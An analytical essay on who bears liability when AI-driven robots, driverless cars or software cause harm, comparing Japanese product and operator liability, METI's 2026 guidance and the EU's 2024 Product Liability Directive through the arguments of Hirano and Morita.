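Suppose a robot maker buys its AI from another company, the AI fails, and a court orders the robot maker to compensate the victim. The Act does not apply to an AI supplier that provided only software. That supplier will bear the cost only if the robot maker wins a recourse claim against it.

The malfunction doctrine can make it harder for a robot maker to recover its losses from the AI supplier. The victim needed to show only that something in the robot was defective, and the court could infer that without an explanation of the failure, so it may never have decided what the defect was. To recover from the supplier, the maker has to show that the fault was in the AI and not in a sensor, a motor or the way its own engineers connected the parts. If it cannot explain the failure, it loses to the supplier as well as the victim.

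This reduces the supplier's reason to make its AI safer. Suppose a correction would cost the supplier 10 million yen and prevent 30 million yen of expected injuries. Let q be the probability that a recourse claim succeeds. The supplier saves money by making the correction only if

10 million < q × 30 million,

so q must be more than one third. If opacity reduces q to one fifth, the supplier expects to pay only 6 million yen and is better off leaving the AI as it is. Society then bears 30 million yen of injuries that it could have avoided for 10 million.

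Hirano calls the result unfair as well as wasteful. He compares it to a bombing raid that knowingly hits the wrong target, with the manufacturer as collateral damage. Manufacturers may leave the market, and the public would then lose useful products. He makes an exception for a manufacturer that developed the product jointly with the AI supplier, because holding it liable may be fair.

The cause of a crash is harder to find when a self-driving car exchanges information with roadside equipment. If a stand-alone car crashes, investigators have to determine whether the fault was in its AI or in the rest of the car. With a connected car, the fault may also be in the roadside equipment or in that equipment's AI, if it has one. The crash may also result from an interaction between two systems that each worked as designed.

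Linked cars may make cases harder for victims too, although Hirano mainly discusses the problem as one for manufacturers. If a roadside system wrongly signalled to the car that a crossing was clear, a defect in the car may have played no part in the crash, and the malfunction doctrine would not make the carmaker liable. A pedestrian would need evidence about both the roadside system and the car.

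### Can companies solve the problem by contract?

Hirano cites a similar argument by Hatsuru Morita, a law professor at Tohoku University, in *AIの法規整をめぐる基本的な考え方* (2017) ("Basic ideas on the legal regulation of AI"). Morita expects that victims, and companies bringing recourse claims, will find it extremely difficult to prove that an AI's design caused an accident. If courts dismiss these claims, liability law will not give companies the right incentives. He suggests either regulating safety directly or changing the rules on proof, for example by making the defendant prove that it was not at fault. He doubts that regulators could keep safety standards up to date with such fast-moving technology.

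But Morita is less worried than Hirano about who pays in the end. He points out that the AI developer and the manufacturer often have a contract and similar bargaining power and access to information, so it may be reasonable to let them decide how to share losses. He also thinks that when a start-up supplies the AI and a large carmaker builds the car, the carmaker should bear the remaining liability, since it can more easily absorb the risk or insure against it.

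This is a good reply to Hirano if the contract avoids the problem of proof. If the supplier promises to pay "if the AI was at fault", the manufacturer still has to prove fault. A promise to pay 40 percent of the damages for any crash while the AI is driving would work better, since a simple record can show who was in control. The supplier would then have a reason to make its AI safer even if nobody could explain a particular crash. The manufacturer could also insist on access to the supplier's records and test results.

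Such contracts have limits. A start-up with 50 million yen cannot keep a promise to pay 500 million, and a small robot maker may have to accept whatever terms a large AI company offers. Insurance could cover the shortfall, but Morita notes that it can weaken the incentive to be careful unless the insurer builds one into the policy. He also suggests that when neither side can observe how carefully the other has worked, a supplier's reputation may matter more than detailed contract terms.

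Contracts are least likely to help when cars are linked to roadside equipment. A carmaker can negotiate with its own AI supplier, but it may have no contract with whoever runs the equipment in each city where its cars travel. If a court infers a defect, the victim can get paid, but the carmaker then has the same problem of proof against the roadside operator. Legislation could ease this problem by changing the rules on evidence. The EU has begun to do this for victims, with rules on disclosure and presumed defects, whereas Japan's 2026 guidance only interprets existing law.

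## How far liability should reach: manufacturers, users, insurers and robots themselves

Hirano wants the law to push companies to prevent accidents, but he does not want it to make them pay for every accident that involves their products. Under that rule, which lawyers call absolute liability, a victim would only have to show that a product caused the harm, not that it was defective.

### Why a manufacturer is not an insurer

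In his 2018 article, Hirano argues that neither Japanese nor American law requires unlimited precautions. A manufacturer must provide the safety a product should normally have, and users must guard against the dangers that remain. He rejects the idea that courts should help victims by always ruling against the wealthiest company. He cites Jun Masuda, who argues that if fair sharing of losses were the only reason for product liability, manufacturers would be doing the work of insurance companies or social insurance.

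Hirano adapts his main example, takeaway coffee, from *Liebeck v. McDonald's*, a 1994 case in which a New Mexico jury awarded 2.7 million dollars. In his version, a customer spills coffee in a car, suffers third-degree burns, and claims that the recipe is defective because restaurants serve their coffee cooler. Hirano calls this a "bilateral risk", meaning that both sides contributed to the accident. The coffee was hot, but the customer spilled it and failed to wipe it off at once.

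He then asks who could have reduced the danger most cheaply. Suppose a chain sells 10 million cups a year, and ten customers suffer burns that cost 3 million yen each, or 30 million yen in total. Cooler coffee would prevent the burns, but if it made each cup worth 10 yen less, customers would lose 100 million yen. If customers could also prevent the burns by taking a little more care, at a cost of 1 yen per cup, the total would be only 10 million yen. The customers are the cheapest risk reducers, so Hirano would leave the loss with them, which gives them a reason to be careful. He warns that making verdicts like the one in *Liebeck* the general rule would create moral hazard, where people take less care because someone else will pay.

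The reasoning is sound, but the result depends on which precautions the court compares. Hirano considers only cooler coffee and a more careful customer. If a better lid cost half a yen per cup and prevented the same burns, the seller would be the cheapest risk reducer, and the lid would be a reasonable alternative design. Customers also have a strong reason to avoid third-degree burns anyway, so refusing them compensation may make them little more careful.

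Hirano takes a further argument from Frank Easterbrook, an American federal appeals judge. In *McMahon v. Bunn-O-Matic* (1998), Easterbrook ruled against Angelina McMahon, a customer who had been burned by coffee and had sued the coffee machine's maker. He wrote that health and accident insurance handles such injuries "without the high costs of adjudication" and without side effects such as lukewarm coffee for everyone else. He held that Indiana law did not make the company an insurer against the ordinary misfortunes of life.

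Easterbrook's point is strongest for medical bills, especially in Japan, where everyone has public health insurance. It is weaker for lost income, which health insurance may not replace. Insurance that the victim buys also doesn't make the manufacturer more careful, so it can replace a lawsuit only where the manufacturer had already taken every worthwhile precaution.

### The pedestrian and the driverless car

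Morita expects many AI accidents to resemble the coffee case, because AI cannot be perfect and the causes often lie partly with the developer and partly with the user. But a pedestrian hit by a driverless car is neither developer nor user. Someone standing on the pavement when a car mounts it had no easy precaution to take, and never chose the product or benefited from it.

One of Hirano's categories seems to fit this case. In *AI's ELSI*, slides from early 2021 on the ethical, legal and social implications of AI, he separates bilateral risks, which both sides can reduce, from unilateral risks, which only one side can. He recommends fault-based liability for bilateral risks because it encourages care, and liability without fault for unilateral risks because it discourages the activity itself. His example of a unilateral risk is using dynamite to demolish a building in a residential area,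 where the neighbours can do nothing to protect themselves.

The pedestrian on the pavement is in much the same position as those neighbours, although Hirano does not apply the distinction to driverless cars in the slides. He quotes the American rule on abnormally dangerous activities, which requires that the activity not be in common use and that it carry a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care. Driverless cars would probably meet neither condition once they are common and crash less often than human drivers. The pedestrian's inability to avoid the accident is a good argument for liability without fault, but this rule is unlikely to impose it.

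Many real crashes are less clear. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit a woman in Arizona. JTTRI, a Japanese transport research institute, reports that video showed her pushing a bicycle across the road, while the driver in the test car did not look ahead until just before the impact. The woman could perhaps have waited, but the company could improve its software or check that its drivers were watching, and either step would protect everyone the cars encountered. The company could therefore probably reduce the risk most cheaply, even though the victim contributed to the accident.

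### Operator liability and compulsory insurance

Japan already has a rule for road accidents that spares the pedestrian most of these arguments. Under Article 3 of the Automobile Liability Security Act, whoever puts a car into use for their own benefit must pay if it kills or injures another person. To avoid liability, this operator must prove that neither the operator nor the driver was careless, that the victim or a third party was at fault, and that the car had no structural defect or malfunction.

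The third condition matters most for a driverless car. If faulty AI steers the car onto the pavement and injures a pedestrian, the operator cannot prove that the car worked properly and has to pay, however careful the operator was. The operator still bears the burden of proof if nobody can explain the AI's behaviour, which helps the pedestrian. Compulsory insurance ensures that there is money to pay, and the state also runs a compensation scheme.

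Operator liability covers only death and injury suffered by other people, not damage to property. An owner whose car drives into a wall would normally have to claim on other insurance or sue the manufacturer.

The transport ministry decided in March 2018 to keep this system for cars at automation levels 3 and 4, as the lawyer Yuka Nakagawa explains in slides on legal responsibility for automated driving. At level 3, a person must take over when the car signals; at level 4, the car needs no human driver within set conditions. The insurer would pay the victim first, then try to recover the money from the manufacturer if the car was at fault. The ministry said it would look at ways to make these claims against manufacturers effective. A member of its study group told the Japan Co-operative Insurance Association that the group had worked only within the framework of compulsory insurance, so it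 did not settle the wider law of manufacturers' liability.

METI says government policy in 2026 is to combine existing law with non-binding rules, and to add regulation only where companies cannot be expected to act voluntarily. Operator liability should therefore still be the starting point for an injured pedestrian. The second half of the 2018 plan, in which insurers sue carmakers, is less secure because Japan has neither a body of court decisions nor an agreed view on how civil liability should deal with autonomous and opaque AI, as METI notes.

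The second half also matters more for deterrence. The owner of a driverless car can maintain it and install updates, but cannot rewrite its software. A taxi company has more influence, because it can choose among manufacturers and keep its cars off the road in bad weather. In most cases, though, the manufacturer or its AI supplier is best able to prevent the accident, and operator liability alone makes someone else pay.

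Insurers could pass some of that cost back through premiums. Suppose each serious crash costs 50 million yen, and one model causes two a year per 10,000 cars while another causes one. The expected annual cost is 10,000 yen per car for the first model and 5,000 yen for the second. If premiums reflected that difference, buyers would have a reason to choose the safer model, and nobody would have to prove a defect. But Japan's compulsory premiums do not vary by model within a class of vehicle, so this incentive has to come from voluntary insurance.

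The remaining option is for the insurer to claim against the manufacturer. An insurer that has paid for several similar crashes has an advantage over an individual victim, because the pattern can support an inference of defect. But an insurer will not spend 5 million yen on experts to recover 1 million. Unless insurers and carmakers agree in advance how to share such losses, manufacturers will never bear many of the smaller ones. Operator liability is a very good way to compensate pedestrians, but by itself it does little for the aim Hirano puts first.

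### Software as a product

Hirano concluded in a 2018 article that the Product Liability Act covers driverless cars and robots, but not AI on its own, such as a program that gives medical advice online. The Act applies to movables, which the Civil Code treats as a kind of thing, and a thing must be tangible. AI is not tangible because it does not take up space as a solid, liquid or gas. METI read the Act the same way in 2026, and agreed that a product with built-in software can be defective.

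Hirano also thinks that applying product liability to software would go against the doctrine's purpose, because it began with manufacturing defects. He writes that scholars may propose the change, but that it is not acceptable as a statement of current law.

The argument from definitions is stronger than the one from product liability's origin. Courts have long extended product liability beyond manufacturing defects, so its origin cannot fix its limits. Software errors also look much like design defects, because every copy of a program contains the same mistake. In his 2018 lecture, Hirano quotes the Restatement's comment that most American courts refuse to impose strict product liability for false information, partly to protect free speech, but that some have imposed it for errors in maps and navigational charts. The Restatement's preferred approach is to treat those errors as misrepresentation.

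The European Union has taken the opposite course by legislation. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, whether the user downloads it, uses it online or buys it inside a machine. The directive came into force in December 2024. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date.

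The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. It must also presume one if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court also presumes a defect or its causal role if the victim shows that it is likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.

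These rules would help address Hirano's concern that an AI supplier can avoid paying for its own mistakes. Under the directive, the victim can sue the supplier of a defective software component as well as the manufacturer of the finished machine, without waiting for the manufacturer to bring a recourse claim. Hirano's reading of Japanese law is probably correct, but his argument about deterrence is a reason to change that law. In December 2025, the Japanese government's Consumer Commission heard two experts on the current state and problems of the Product Liability Act (消費者委員会, 2025).

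A second European proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made negligence claims over AI easier to prove. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Each country's law therefore still governs negligence claims, including many claims against companies that use AI but did not make it.

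### Japan's 2026 guidance

The guidance on civil liability for AI that METI published in April 2026 does not bind courts. Its main contribution is to distinguish AI that assists human judgement from AI that replaces it.

When AI assists a person, that person makes the final decision and remains responsible for it. METI gives the example of a delivery driver who follows an AI's route down a road too narrow for the vehicle and causes an accident. The AI had no information about the road's actual condition, so the driver should have judged whether it was safe. Normally, the driver would be negligent and the employer would also be liable. The AI's developer would rarely be liable if it had explained the system's limits.

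METI supports this with a 2018 Fukushima District Court ruling. A driver had followed a car navigation system onto a narrow road with overhanging trees, scratched the car, and sued the system's makers. The court rejected the claim because the makers had warned users to follow actual road conditions and the driver was in the best position to see them.

AI counts as replacing human judgement only if it does something that would be impractical with a person checking each decision, for instance because there are too many. It must also be accurate and safe enough, which for now usually means at least as good as an ordinary person doing the same work. The company using it then no longer has to check every output, but it must choose a suitable system, build a sensible process around it and keep monitoring how well it works. Developers have heavier duties than with AI that assists human judgement,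 because no person checks for mistakes before they cause harm.

METI borrows this approach from two Supreme Court rulings on cash machines. In 1993, the court held that a bank was normally protected when a machine paid out to someone with a genuine card and the right code. In 2003, it added that, to be protected, the bank must have taken care over the whole system to keep unauthorised people out as far as possible. Nobody expects a bank clerk to approve each withdrawal, so the court looked at how the bank had set up and run the machines.

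The approach is sensible, but it can leave victims with nothing. Suppose a program makes 100,000 decisions a day and wrongly harms 100 people, where human staff would have harmed 200. If the company using it and the developer both took reasonable care, neither is negligent, and the Product Liability Act does not apply to the program alone. The 100 victims bear their own losses even though the company has gained from automation. Hirano's rejection of absolute liability is easier to defend when the victim is a customer burned by hot coffee than when it is one of these people, who may have had no way to protect themselves. People harmed by self-driving mobile robots, which METI places in its chapter on AI that may replace human judgement, can at least use the Product Liability Act as well.

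### Should the robot itself be liable?

In 2017, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider whether the most advanced autonomous robots should one day become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Supporters of electronic personhood suggest that a robot could have a status similar to that of a company, which is already a legal person that can own money and be sued. This status would not require the robot to be conscious or to have human rights.

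The attraction of holding the robot itself liable is that the victim would have one obvious defendant. Suppose a delivery robot injures someone, and its manufacturer, AI supplier and owner blame one another. If the robot had its own fund or insurance, that could pay the victim straight away, and the three could argue about the cost later.

But the money would still have to come from people or companies. If a robot has a fund of 10 million yen and causes harm worth 100 million, either someone else pays the remaining 90 million or the victim bears that loss. If the law limited liability to the fund, a manufacturer would have little financial reason to prevent any harm above 10 million yen. Compulsory insurance pays the victim just as quickly and still leaves the manufacturer liable, as Japan's system for cars shows. Losing money also does not deter a robot the way it deters a company, whose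 owners and managers want to keep that money.

More than 150 experts opposed giving robots legal personality in an open letter in 2018. They argued that the idea overestimated what robots could do, and that the comparison with companies failed because people direct companies. The European Parliament changed its position in October 2020, saying that AI systems did not need legal personality. It instead proposed liability without fault for operators of high-risk AI, a plan Hirano examines in his 2021 slides.

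Hirano does not say in his 2018 article or his 2021 slides whether he supports electronic personhood. In the slides, he asks whether a scheme like New Zealand's, which compensates accident victims without a lawsuit, might be better than civil liability, because lawsuits are expensive and the wrong person may be blamed. He then asks whether "a legal entity w/ enough capital in a vehicle" might be better, but does not explain this idea.

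### When an autonomous weapon kills

Responsibility is hardest to assign when an autonomous weapon unlawfully kills civilians, because the commander may not have chosen the target and the programmer may not have foreseen the attack. In an article on general-purpose AI, Hirano notes that human rights groups campaigning to ban such weapons have used films like *The Terminator* to make their case.

In his 2018 article, he reports another answer from American legal scholars, who propose using product liability to hold the manufacturer accountable. He finds it interesting that people expect this of product liability, but does not work out how it would work in practice.

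The proposal fits his emphasis on deterrence. A weapon that mistakes an ambulance for a tank could be defective in the same way as a robot without a kill switch. But if a commander sends a working weapon into a crowded market, the weapon may do exactly what its designers promised, and the fault is the commander's. American law also gives military contractors a defence when they follow the government's specifications. Even a successful claim would produce only compensation, and many people who worry about accountability for such killings want someone to stand trial.
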